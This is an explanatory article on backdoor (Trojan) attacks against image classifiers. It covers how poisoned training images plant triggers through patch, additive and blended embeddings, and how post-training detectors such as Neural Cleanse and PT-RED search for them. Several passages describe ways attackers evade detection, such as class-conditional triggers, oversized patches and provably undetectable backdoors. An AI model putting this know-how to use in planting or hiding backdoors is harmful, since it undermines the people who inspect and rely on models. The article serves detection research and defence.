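# Backdoor trigger embeddings in image classifiers, and why detectors built for one kind miss others

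## The attack and what the inspector of a classifier knows

A backdoored image classifier sorts ordinary pictures correctly, but it assigns a picture to a class the attacker chose whenever a certain pattern or change, called the trigger, is present. Backdoors are also called Trojans. To add a trigger, the attacker can, for example, paste a small patch over one corner of a picture, add a perturbation too faint to notice, or blend in a second picture. Many detectors search for a trigger of one form, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) warn in *MM-BD* that these detectors may fail when the attacker used another. They may fail because of what the attack does to a classifier and how little of the attack an inspector can see afterwards.

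### Training a classifier with a backdoor in it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one of $K$ classes. In this field it is nearly always a deep neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the highest probability. Training runs the network on images with known labels, measures its error, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Because training doesn't specify which features of a stop sign matter, the network can learn any regularity that reduces the error, including one that an attacker supplies.

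Most experiments on backdoors use small public image collections. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as automobile, truck and bird. GTSRB contains about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, some with many more images than others. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images of 64 by 64 pixels.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that later work treats as the classical one. The attacker takes some training images from one or more source classes, adds the trigger to each, changes their labels to the target class, and leaves them in the training set. The classifier easily learns to associate the trigger with the target class because the trigger looks the same in every altered image and always comes with the same label. The poisoning rate, which is the share of training images the attacker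 has altered, can be small.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) give a typical case in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*. They took 1,000 automobile images from CIFAR-10, added a faint pattern to each, labelled them "truck", and mixed them into the 50,000 ordinary training images, for a poisoning rate of about 2%. They repeated this for 25 classifiers. On average, the classifiers classified 97.4% of automobile test images with the pattern as trucks. Their accuracy on clean test images averaged 91.2%, compared with 91.5% for 25 classifiers without a backdoor.

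Those figures correspond to the two conditions of a successful attack. The attack success rate, the share of triggered source-class images that the model assigns to the target class, has to be high. Accuracy on clean images has to stay where it was, because that is what a buyer checks. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user holds back a validation set from the trainer and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set reaches an agreed level. The validation images contain no trigger, so they don't activate the backdoor.

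The attack worked well in their tests. They built backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits with a single bright pixel as the trigger, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell. Their street-sign detector, with a yellow square as the trigger, misclassified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

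Wang and colleagues' *MM-BD* reports the same two quantities for several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten attacks each:

| Trigger | Source classes | Altered images added | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | – | 0 | – | 91.64% |
| Small patch of random noise | 1 | 500 | 99.41% | 91.63% |
| Small patch of random noise | 9 | 500 | 99.92% | 91.59% |
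| One brightened pixel | 1 | 1,000 | 91.09% | 91.80% |
| Small patch, blended in at 20% | 1 | 1,000 | 96.36% | 91.35% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 1 | 2,000 | 99.94% | 91.31% |

The number of altered images differs between triggers because the researchers chose each number to make the attack work. The largest loss of accuracy is a third of a percentage point. Xiang and colleagues found a spread of about that size among clean classifiers they had trained the same way, so even a buyer who knew exactly what accuracy to expect could conclude nothing from such a drop.

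Published success rates are not always comparable, because researchers count different images. Xiang and colleagues count only triggered test images from the source class. The formula in a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, uses the whole test set. Suppose there are ten equally large classes, and an attack moves every triggered image from one source class to the target class without affecting the other classes. Its success rate is 100% over the source class but about 20% over the whole test set, and half of that 20% comes from images that already belonged to the target class.

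### Which classes the trigger moves

In an all-to-one attack, every class except the target is a source class. A one-to-one attack has a single source class, as with the automobiles and trucks. Gu and colleagues tried one-to-one attacks on all 90 ordered pairs of digits. They also built an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger shifts each digit's label to the next digit, so every class is both a source and a target. The network gave the shifted label to more than 99% of triggered images.

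When an attacker poisons images from only one source class, the trigger often works on other classes too. Xiang and colleagues put the trigger from their one-to-one attacks on test images of the eight classes that the attacker had not touched, and many of the classifiers assigned a large share of those images to the target class. They call this collateral damage and explain that some classes share features with the source class, and nothing in the poisoned data trains the network to treat them differently. This helps an inspector because it makes a one-to-one backdoor look partly like an all-to-one backdoor, which is easier to find.

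A careful attacker can close the leak with a class-conditional trigger, one that acts only on images of the source class. The attacker also puts the trigger on images from other classes but leaves their labels correct. The trigger alone then doesn't predict the label, and the network can reduce its error only by responding to the trigger and the source class together. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, often used such triggers in its test models, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). It built 19,264 models for image, text and other tasks, about half of them with backdoors, and some of its image classifiers had as many as four triggers. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) developed an attack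 on the same principle and found it substantially harder to detect than ordinary poisoning.

Many detectors pool clean images from all the other classes and search for one small change that sends the whole pool to a suspected target class. If the trigger is class-conditional, such a change may not exist. The inspector can instead search every ordered pair of classes, but for $K$ classes that takes $K(K-1)$ searches, which is 90 for CIFAR-10, 1,806 for GTSRB and 39,800 for TinyImageNet. Wang and colleagues ran a pairwise detector for comparison in *MM-BD*. They searched every pair on CIFAR-10 but ran only one search per target class on the larger datasets, because repeated experiments would otherwise have taken too long.

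### What the inspector has to work with

Post-training detection means deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor without access to its training data. That data is often unavailable. Yang and colleagues note that a government agency may buy a model with no right to see the training set. The data behind an old system may be lost. Xiang and colleagues mention the users of a phone app, perhaps millions of them, who have the app's classifier but not the images that trained it. Adapting a downloaded model to a new task does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs on clean images of Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

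In most of this literature, the inspector can run the model freely and read its weights. The inspector may also have a small set of clean, correctly labelled images from every class; Xiang and colleagues used 100 per class. The inspector does not know the trigger, how the attacker embedded it, the source classes, the target class, or whether there was an attack at all. There is also no clean model for the same task to compare with. Wang and colleagues, in *MM-BD*, justify this assumption by noting that anyone who had a clean model could use it instead. The clean set is too small for retraining from scratch, and *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) adds that the inspector lacks the resources to do so.

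Some experiments relax these terms. In *Neural Cleanse*, an early and much-copied detection method, Wang, Yao and colleagues assume only that the inspector has some correctly labelled samples, but their experiments ran the search on the training set. They report that test images work about as well. For each round of its competition, TrojAI released a collection of models, with clean and backdoored examples, on which teams could develop their detectors. Xiang and colleagues had called that kind of help unrealistic in practice. Detection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what data and models were available to the detector.

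Two other kinds of defence have one advantage over post-training inspection, because they can encounter the trigger itself. Someone who screens the training data has the altered images among the data. A common method is to train a network on the suspect data and check whether the images of any one class form two separate groups in the network's internal features, one clean and one triggered. Someone who screens inputs at run time receives the trigger when the attacker uses it, and can test, for instance, whether the prediction stays unusually constant when other images are laid over the input. The post-training inspector has no triggered images and must look for any evidence in the weights, but can reject a model before anyone relies on it.

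The attacker's powers vary too. The basic attacker in *MM-BD* can only add images to the training set. In Gu and colleagues' work, the attacker is the company that trains the model, and it can alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand. An attacker with that much control can also train the model to defeat a particular detector.

A patch that makes a classifier assign many images to one class may be a backdoor trigger, but it may also be an adversarial perturbation, which someone finds by optimisation after training and which exploits a weakness nobody planted. Reese and colleagues write that the two behave very similarly, and that false positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI. Many of these false positives came from plain misclassification. The programme's test team tried to reduce the confusion by making its models accurate and robust, but did not eliminate it.

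*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that an inspector cannot detect. For certain learning algorithms that use random features, this holds even if the inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data. These constructions differ greatly from adding relabelled photographs to a dataset, so searching for ordinary backdoors can still be useful. But they mean that a clean inspection result cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

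### One number per class, then an outlier test

Because the inspector has no clean model for comparison, most detectors compare the suspect model's classes with one another. The inspector treats each class as the possible target and computes a detection statistic for it. This might be the size of the smallest patch that makes the model assign other classes' images to that class, or the largest margin by which the class's logit can exceed the others. If one class's statistic is far from the rest, the detector reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

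How far is far? *Neural Cleanse* uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. For statistics $s_1, \dots, s_K$ with median $m$, the anomaly index of class $c$ is

$$a_c = \frac{|s_c - m|}{1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_j |s_j - m|}.$$

The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. Suppose the smallest effective patches for ten classes have sizes 12, 40, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55, 58 and 60. The median is 48.5, and the median absolute deviation from it is 6.5, or 9.64 after multiplying by the constant. The class with size 12 therefore has an index of 36.5 / 9.64, or about 3.8. No other class exceeds 1.2. A class counts as suspicious only if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

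An index above 2 is supposed to mean more than 95% confidence, but that applies to a single class, and the inspector tests all of them. If the ten statistics of a clean model were independent and normal, about a fifth of clean models would have at least one statistic more than two standard deviations below the centre. Xiang and colleagues found a similar rate when they ran *Neural Cleanse* with its default settings on 25 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and it flagged four.

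A test that takes the number of classes into account starts from the most extreme statistic, $s_{\max}$, after rescaling if necessary so that large values are the suspicious ones. The inspector fits a distribution $H_0$ to the other $K-1$ values, as a picture of what unaffected classes look like, and computes

$$p = 1 - H_0(s_{\max})^{K-1}.$$

This is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ ordinary values would reach $s_{\max}$ by chance, and the detector reports a backdoor when $p < 0.05$. With ten classes, a value that an ordinary class would exceed 1% of the time gives $p \approx 0.09$, so the detector doesn't report a backdoor. It reports one only if an ordinary class would exceed the value less than about 0.6% of the time.

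In principle, the threshold of 0.05 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. Wang and colleagues, using this test in *MM-BD*, measured 11.3% on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the excess to estimating the distribution from only nine values. Leaving out the top value also makes the fitted curve too narrow for a clean model, where that value is ordinary. In their pairwise version, Xiang and colleagues correct for this by fitting the remaining values as a sample whose upper end is missing.

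Both tests need most classes to be unaffected. *Neural Cleanse* assumes this because an attacker who wants to stay hidden will not plant many backdoors in one model. An all-to-all attack violates the assumption by making every class a target, which leaves no ordinary values for comparison. The tests can also fail when there is only one target class. Yang and colleagues point out that at a low poisoning rate, the trigger may change the target class's statistic too little for the tests to detect, even though the backdoor works. Some classes are also so distinctive that they produce extreme statistics without a trigger. Such a class causes a false alarm in a clean model, and in a backdoored model it can score as high as the real target, so that the target no longer stands out.

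## Ways of putting a trigger into an image

Anyone searching a classifier for a trigger has to assume something about how triggers change images. The rule that turns a clean image into a triggered one is called the embedding function. Most published experiments use one of three embedding functions, and their differences can be seen in single pixels.

### The three basic functions

Let $x$ be the clean image and $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the trigger. Each is an array with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). Papers often divide them by 255, so a change of "3/255" means three levels of brightness. Wang and colleagues define the three functions in *MM-BD* as follows.

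Patch replacement is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot u.$$

The array $u$ holds the patch. The mask $m$ is 1 at every pixel the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The patch replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1, and the rest of the image stays the same.

An additive embedding is

$$\tilde{x} = [x+v]_c.$$

The perturbation $v$ gives an amount to add to each colour channel of each pixel. The amounts can be negative. They can also be zero over most of the image, so the formula needs no mask. The brackets with the subscript $c$ denote clipping, which sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 255 to 255.

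A blended embedding is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot u.$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the opacity of the second pattern. At $\alpha = 0.2$, each covered pixel becomes 80% of its original value plus 20% of the pattern's value. The mask can cover a small square or the whole image. A weighted average of two valid pixel values is always valid, so this function needs no clipping.

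Suppose three grey pixels have the values 20 (dark), 128 (mid-grey) and 240 (bright). The pattern $u$ is 200 at each of them, the additive perturbation is +75, and the blend has opacity 0.2.

| Embedding | Dark pixel (20) | Mid-grey pixel (128) | Bright pixel (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch replacement | 200 (+180) | 200 (+72) | 200 (−40) |
| Additive | 95 (+75) | 203 (+75) | 255 (+15) |
| Blended | 56 (+36) | 142 (+14) | 232 (−8) |

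Replacement gives every pixel the same final value, while addition changes them all by the same amount, except that clipping stops the bright pixel at 255 when it would have reached 315. Blending moves each pixel a fifth of the way towards 200, which brightens the first two and darkens the third.

### How the functions are related

When $\alpha = 1$, the blending formula becomes the replacement formula. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, which introduced blending to the field. In their example, a pair of glasses pasted onto photographs of faces is half-transparent at low $\alpha$ and opaque at $\alpha = 1$.

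The relation to the additive function is less direct. Rearranging the blending formula gives

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha m\odot(u-x).$$

Blending also adds something to the image, but the amount added to each pixel depends on its original value. In the table, the changes +36, +14 and −8 are each a fifth of the difference between 200 and the original value. An additive trigger adds the same $v$ to every image, except where pixel values are clipped.

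The way a trigger is inserted affects how much of the original image remains. Suppose two photographs differ by 100 levels at some pixel. Adding the same trigger to both leaves the difference at 100, if neither value is clipped. Blending the trigger in at 20% opacity reduces the difference to 80, and replacing the pixel with the trigger reduces it to zero.

The way a trigger is embedded also affects whether it can be removed. If the trigger is a pattern $v$ added to the image, subtracting $v$ restores the original exactly when no pixel was clipped, and otherwise leaves an error at each pixel no larger than the largest entry of $v$. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) uses this in a defence for people who hold the training data. The defender estimates $v$, subtracts it from the training images of the suspected target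 class, and discards those whose predicted class then changes. To remove a blended trigger, someone who knew the pattern $u$ and its blending weight $\alpha$ would have to subtract $\alpha u$ and then divide by $1-\alpha$. An opaque patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so they can't be recovered.

All three functions multiply the old pixel value by a factor and add a constant. The factor is 1 for addition, 0 for replacement and $1-\alpha$ for blending. Xiang and colleagues also mention multiplicative triggers, which rescale pixels without adding a constant. Blending in a black pattern produces a trigger of this kind, since only $(1-\alpha)x$ remains when $u = 0$.

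Overwriting pixels and adding a perturbation can give identical results on particular images. Gu and colleagues put their single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of each digit image, after checking that this corner is dark in every clean image. Overwriting a 0 with $u$ gives the same result as adding $u$, so this early trigger fits both formulas. On any image, adding 255 to a channel and clipping the result gives 255, and subtracting 255 and clipping gives 0. An additive perturbation can therefore reproduce any patch made only of 0s and 255s, such as a white square or a pure yellow one. That perturbation has to be as large as possible, so a detector that looks for small perturbations is unlikely to find it. A patch with values in between, such as random noise, has no additive equivalent that works on all images.

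Some detectors also use a more flexible mask. In *Neural Cleanse*, as Xiang and colleagues write its formula, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. The product $\alpha m$ is then also a permitted mask, so a blended trigger is a patch with a faint mask. Although *Neural Cleanse* is usually described as a patch detector, its formula therefore covers blended triggers too. It can only approximate an additive trigger, because it can't add any of the pattern without removing some of the original pixel.

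### Why "additive blending" is a confusing name

The phrase "additive blending" combines the names of two functions that the detection literature separates. Adding 20% of the pattern's brightness without first dimming the image gives an additive trigger with $v = \alpha m\odot u$, or +40 in the example above. The three pixels become 60, 168 and 255, while blending at 20% gives 56, 142 and 232. The results are close on the dark pixel but 26 levels apart on the mid-grey one, and the additive trigger brightens the bright pixel while blending darkens it. Readers can tell which function a paper used for its "additive" or "blended" triggers by checking whether its formula scales down the original image.

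A citation to the paper by Chen and colleagues doesn't establish whether a trigger function is additive or blended. Wang and colleagues cite it for both, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, cite it for the additive one. Chen and colleagues mix a cartoon or a noise pattern $k$ into an arbitrary photograph $x$ using $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, which is a blend. They use a clipped sum elsewhere, to add fresh random noise of at most five levels to a trigger that is one particular photograph of a face. The noise imitates the variation between cameras.

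The word "additive" can also refer to triggers that replace pixels rather than adding to them. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), whose experiments include 600 backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, uses "additive patch" for a trigger family that includes an opaque white square.

### What keeps a trigger inconspicuous

Each formula has a quantity that an attacker can keep small, which for patch replacement is the number of covered pixels. A 3 by 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, less than 1%. The patch is still visible to anyone who looks closely, so some attackers choose an object that plausibly belongs in the scene. The usual example is glasses on a face. A person can wear glasses in front of a camera, whereas blending a pattern over the whole image is much harder to do there.

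An additive trigger can be faint everywhere or strong in a few places. Xiang and colleagues tested both kinds in 2019. Their global pattern changed each affected value by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, a little over one brightness level, and was invisible even under careful inspection. Their local pattern changed one colour channel in each of four pixels, and a person could find it only by examining the image closely.

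A fainter trigger doesn't always work for the attacker. With the global pattern, the attack success rate rose with the strength of the perturbation. With a few pixels, it fluctuated wildly at low strengths and settled down only at higher ones. A suggested explanation is that a randomly chosen pixel sometimes lies in a busy part of many images, where the network has trouble learning a slight change.

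For a blended trigger, the quantity kept small is the opacity, $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues compared a Hello Kitty cartoon with a pattern of random noise and found that they could blend in the noise at a higher opacity before people noticed it. When they used a pair of glasses as the trigger, they made it faint in the training images ($\alpha = 0.2$), because someone might look through those. The backdoor still worked when they later used the same glasses fully opaque, as a person would wear them. A single attack can therefore use two embedding functions, blending in training and patch replacement in use, and the images that activate a backdoor needn't look like the ones that created it.

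### The standard test patterns

The comparison of detectors in *MM-BD* uses five triggers, and similar ones recur throughout the literature. Wang and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Name | Embedding | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Additive | Every second pixel, as on a chessboard, brightened by 3 levels in all channels |
| 1-pixel | Additive | One pixel, chosen at random for each attack, brightened by 75 levels in all channels |
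| BadNet | Patch replacement | A 3 by 3 patch of random noise (5 by 5 on TinyImageNet) |
| Unicolor | Patch replacement | A 3 by 3 patch of a single colour |
| Blend | Blended | A 3 by 3 noise patch at 20% opacity |

The two additive patterns differ greatly in the number of pixels they change, half the image for the chessboard and one for the single pixel, but they are close in Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). On a CIFAR-10 image, ignoring clipping, the norm is about 118 levels for the chessboard and about 130 for the single pixel.

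Xiang and colleagues used a wider range of additive patterns in their 2020 paper. The two global patterns were a chessboard with changes of 2 levels and a grid that brightened a quarter of the pixels by 3 levels. The four local patterns were a cross, a square, an L shape and a scatter of four pixels, with changes of 70 to 96 levels. A local additive trigger can resemble a patch in size and position, but it tints the pixels beneath it instead of covering them.

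When a detector seems to recover only part of a trigger, that part may be all the classifier learned. In that paper's attack with the four scattered pixels, the defence recovered only the topmost one, and the researchers report that this pixel was the actual trigger the classifier had learned.

The same name can refer to different test patterns. The original BadNets triggers included pictures of a bomb and a flower as well as the bright pixel and the yellow square. In *MM-BD*, "BadNet" means a patch of random noise. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* it means a white patch in the corner, and *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also describes a white square. A detector tested "against BadNets" may have been tested on any of these patterns.

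The patch formula also simplifies some of the attacks it describes, because it uses one mask for all images. Gu and colleagues scaled their yellow square to the size of each traffic sign. In the TrojAI programme, the test team placed coloured polygons on the sign or in the background. The formula still holds for each image, but $m$ and $u$ vary between images.

TrojAI's triggers could also be conditional. As Reese and colleagues describe them, a spatial-conditional trigger works only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign. A spectral-conditional trigger works only in a certain colour, so a red polygon might activate the backdoor while a blue one does not. The embedding function stays the same, but a search can find the right trigger shape and still fail to activate the backdoor because the place or colour is wrong.

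### Triggers outside the three formulas

In all three formulas, a pixel's new value depends only on its old value and on constants the attacker has fixed. This is not true of several other kinds of trigger.

Warping moves parts of the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, shift the image by a small, smooth displacement field, so that

$$\tilde{x}(p) = x(p + d(p)),$$

where $p$ is a position in the image and $d(p)$ is the displacement there. If the shifted position falls between pixels, interpolation fills in the value. In a patch of even blue sky this changes nothing, while along a sharp edge the same displacement can change a pixel a great deal. No fixed $v$ or $u$ describes that. Nguyen and Tran chose warping because people are bad at noticing slight distortions and networks are very good at it. They also found that their networks at first "cheated" and learned pixel-level artefacts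 of the operation instead of the warp. As with the four scattered pixels, what a classifier learns can differ from what the attacker meant to teach it.

Quantisation reduces the number of brightness levels in an image. The Bpp attack, which Wang and colleagues list among the more advanced ones, uses it as a trigger. With 32 evenly spaced levels instead of the usual 256, the three pixels from the first example go from 20, 128 and 240 to about 16, 132 and 239. The changes are small, and some pixels get brighter while others get darker, because each moves to the nearest permitted level.

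A trigger can also be a colour filter, which mixes the image's colour channels. Reese and colleagues call these "instagram-triggers", after the filters in photo apps, and give a sepia tone over the whole image as an example. In a typical sepia filter, a pixel's new red value depends on its old red, green and blue values. Reese and colleagues note that such triggers challenge the many detection methods that look for a compact patch.

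Warps, quantisation and colour filters are transformation triggers, which change the whole image without adding a fixed pattern. The boundary of this group isn't sharp. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues list reflections, such as those from a window pane, among the natural-looking triggers and count them as transformations. But a reflection adds the light of one scene to the light of another, so the arithmetic is close to the additive and blended formulas.

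Frequency-domain triggers are another borderline case. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and these triggers change the strength of chosen patterns. If the attacker always adds the same pattern at the same strength, a given pixel changes by the same amount in every image, so this is an ordinary additive trigger that covers the whole image.

Abbasi and colleagues also describe image-scaling attacks, which hide a trigger so that it appears only after a common resizing operation. A person looking at the full-size file would not see the trigger that the classifier receives.

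Input-dependent triggers use a different pattern for each image. In one attack in the same survey, a second network generates a trigger for each picture, and its training discourages triggers that would also work on other pictures. In another, an encoder hides a short string of bits in each image as a faint perturbation. Blending also changes every image differently, but it uses one fixed pattern, so an inspector who recovered it could use it on any picture. Input-dependent triggers have no such pattern. Wang and colleagues argue that the different patterns still resemble one another in the network's internal features.

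An attack called LOTUS divides the images into groups and gives each group its own trigger, according to *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026). It falls between attacks that use one fixed trigger and attacks that use a new one for every image.

### Other ways of classifying triggers

The three formulas sort triggers by what happens to the pixel values. Surveys often sort them by appearance or origin instead, so the same word can have a different meaning there. Abbasi and colleagues use four types: patch, blended, semantic and transformation. Their blended type includes low-opacity overlays, invisible perturbations and frequency-domain patterns. They have no separate additive type, so the faint chessboard could count as blended, or as a transformation, since that type includes some perturbations of limited size. The types overlap so much that the 2017 paper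 by Chen and colleagues appears under all four.

This classification is adequate for describing how an attack looks to a person but too coarse for judging a detector. A method said to "handle blended triggers", in the survey's sense, might have been tested only on 20% overlays and not on additive perturbations.

Other papers classify triggers differently. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) divides them into patch-based, blended and dynamic (input-dependent) triggers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* separates input-space triggers, which are simple patterns such as a white patch, from feature-space triggers, which come from complex transformations. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* matches the three formulas most closely. It lists patch, blended and perturbation triggers, and treats warping and generated triggers as more complex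 mechanisms.

The survey's semantic type has no counterpart among the formulas. A semantic trigger is something that occurs naturally in pictures, such as an accessory, the colour of someone's clothes or an object in the background. If the attacker pastes glasses onto a face, the embedding is patch replacement with a glasses-shaped mask. But an attacker can also collect photographs of people already wearing glasses and change only the labels, in which case there is no embedding function because no pixels are edited. Abbasi and colleagues mention research on searching large image collections for everyday objects that could serve as triggers in this way.

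## Searching for a patch or for an added perturbation

An inspector without triggered images can still search for a change to clean images that would activate a backdoor, a process called trigger inversion. The inspector picks a class and describes a possible trigger by a set of numbers. An optimiser then adjusts those numbers until applying the trigger to clean images from other classes makes the network assign them to the chosen class. The network's weights stay fixed. The inspector must first choose an embedding function, because it determines which numbers the optimiser can adjust. Neural Cleanse searches for a patch and PT-RED for an added perturbation, and most later inversion methods modify one of the two.

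A large enough change will make a classifier assign images to almost any class, with or without a backdoor, so the evidence for a backdoor is how small the change can be.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al.) starts from a bound. Let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest change that sends images of every other class to class $t$. If an attacker has planted a trigger that does this, the trigger is one such change, so $\delta_t$ can't exceed the trigger's size. For an ordinary class, the change has to make images of everything else look like that class to the network, so it should be much larger. The bound follows from the definition of $\delta_t$, but the claim about ordinary classes is an assumption about how networks behave, and most of the method's errors come from cases where it fails.

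For each class $t$, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\,u}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot u)\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ gives the network's class probabilities, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network gives class $t$ a high probability. The mask $m$ has one value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels, and its size $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of these values. Attackers mostly use masks of 0s and 1s, but optimising in small steps requires the values in between. An opaque 3 by 3 pixel patch has a mask size of 9, and the same patch at 20% opacity has a mask size of 1.8.

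The optimiser adjusts the mask and the pattern together. The weight $\lambda$ balances the size of the mask against how reliably it sends images to class $t$. Wang and colleagues change $\lambda$ during the search so that the mask shrinks while more than 99% of the images are still classified as $t$. They repeat the search for each of the $K$ classes and record the final mask sizes. They treat a class as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its anomaly index, based on the median absolute deviation, exceeds 2.

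In the earlier example with ten classes, the smallest patch had size 12 and an index of 3.8. Suppose the attacker had used a larger patch, and the search had returned a size of 30. The median would still be 48.5 and the scaled deviation still 9.64, so the index would be 18.5 / 9.64, or 1.9. The target class would still have the smallest mask by ten pixels, but the test would pass the model as clean.

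Wang and colleagues found this limit on GTSRB by enlarging a white square from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, the target class no longer stood out. The limit depends on how large a patch the ordinary classes need, which tends to grow with the number of classes. The method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in a face-recognition dataset of 1,283 people, but only up to 18% with ten classes of handwritten digits.

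The outlier test can fail even when the searches succeed. When the researchers planted separate backdoors for more than eight of the 43 GTSRB classes, the anomaly index became unreliable, although every target class still had a smaller mask than every ordinary class. They suggest that cautious inspectors also examine the recovered patterns. This is good advice, because a single index per model doesn't show how the other classes scored. *Neural Cleanse* plots the index this way, and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) defines it this way.

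In the basic experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their six clean counterparts stayed below 2. For the model that recognized 1,283 people, the method flagged 23 untargeted classes along with the real target. It correctly identified the model as backdoored but left 24 candidates for the person the attacker had chosen.

#### What the search recovers

The recovered patch is often smaller than the attacker's. For a 16-pixel square on handwritten digits, the recovered mask had a size of 12, and for a 576-pixel square on face photographs, it had a size of 171. Wang and colleagues give two reasons: the network may not have learned the exact trigger, and the penalty on the mask removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

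They also tested two models from an attack that designs its trigger to excite particular neurons (the network's internal units). For these models, the recovered masks were less than a fifth of the size of the real triggers and lay in a different part of the image, but the real and recovered triggers both strongly activated the same backdoor-related neurons. A recovered patch is therefore evidence that the model has a shortcut to some class, but it may look nothing like the attacker's trigger.

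The search can also return something unrelated to any backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a poor local solution and miss the patch attacks it was built to detect. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it recovered for the class "airplane" resembled a real airplane, which a network should classify as "airplane" even without a backdoor.

A statement that a model "passed Neural Cleanse" also means little without the settings. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) had trouble choosing $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10. Badly chosen values gave either a small mask that moved too few images or a sprawling pattern unrelated to the real trigger. In the experiments for PT-RED, Xiang and colleagues ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on the same 25 clean classifiers, varying $\lambda$, the norm and the share of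 images the patch had to move. The versions raised between one and seven false alarms each.

#### Run time

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the model that recognizes 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early and continuing only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread of mask sizes. For a backdoor that works only on images from some classes, they propose searching each pair of source and target classes separately. This worked on the one pair of digits they tried.

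### PT-RED: the smallest added perturbation for each pair

Xiang and colleagues designed PT-RED (from "post-training" and "reverse-engineering defence") to detect triggers too faint to see. It starts with pairs of source and target classes and relies on a known property of clean networks. A very small perturbation can change the prediction for one image, but a single perturbation that changes it for a whole class must be much larger. A backdoor breaks this pattern because its trigger is a small perturbation that works on the whole source class.

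For each source class $s$ and target class $t$, the inspector wants to solve

$$\min_{v}\ d(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\mathbf{1}\big[f([x+v]_c)=t\big]\ \ge\ \pi .$$

$D_s$ contains the clean images of class $s$, and $f$ now stands for the predicted class. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the perturbation must change the predicted class of at least a fraction $\pi$ of the images. Xiang and colleagues use $\pi = 0.8$ and usually measure the perturbation's size by its Euclidean norm.

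An optimiser can't follow the gradient of a count, which stays constant and then jumps. The method therefore minimises a smooth substitute, the negative of the average probability that the network gives to class $t$:

$$J_{st}(v)=-\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}p\big(t\mid[x+v]_c\big).$$

The search starts from $v=0$ and takes small steps that reduce $J_{st}$. After each step it counts the moved images, and it stops as soon as their share reaches $\pi$. The perturbation stays small because the search starts from zero and stops early; $J_{st}$ has no penalty for size. The result needn't be the smallest possible perturbation, as long as the perturbations for backdoored pairs are far smaller than those for the rest.

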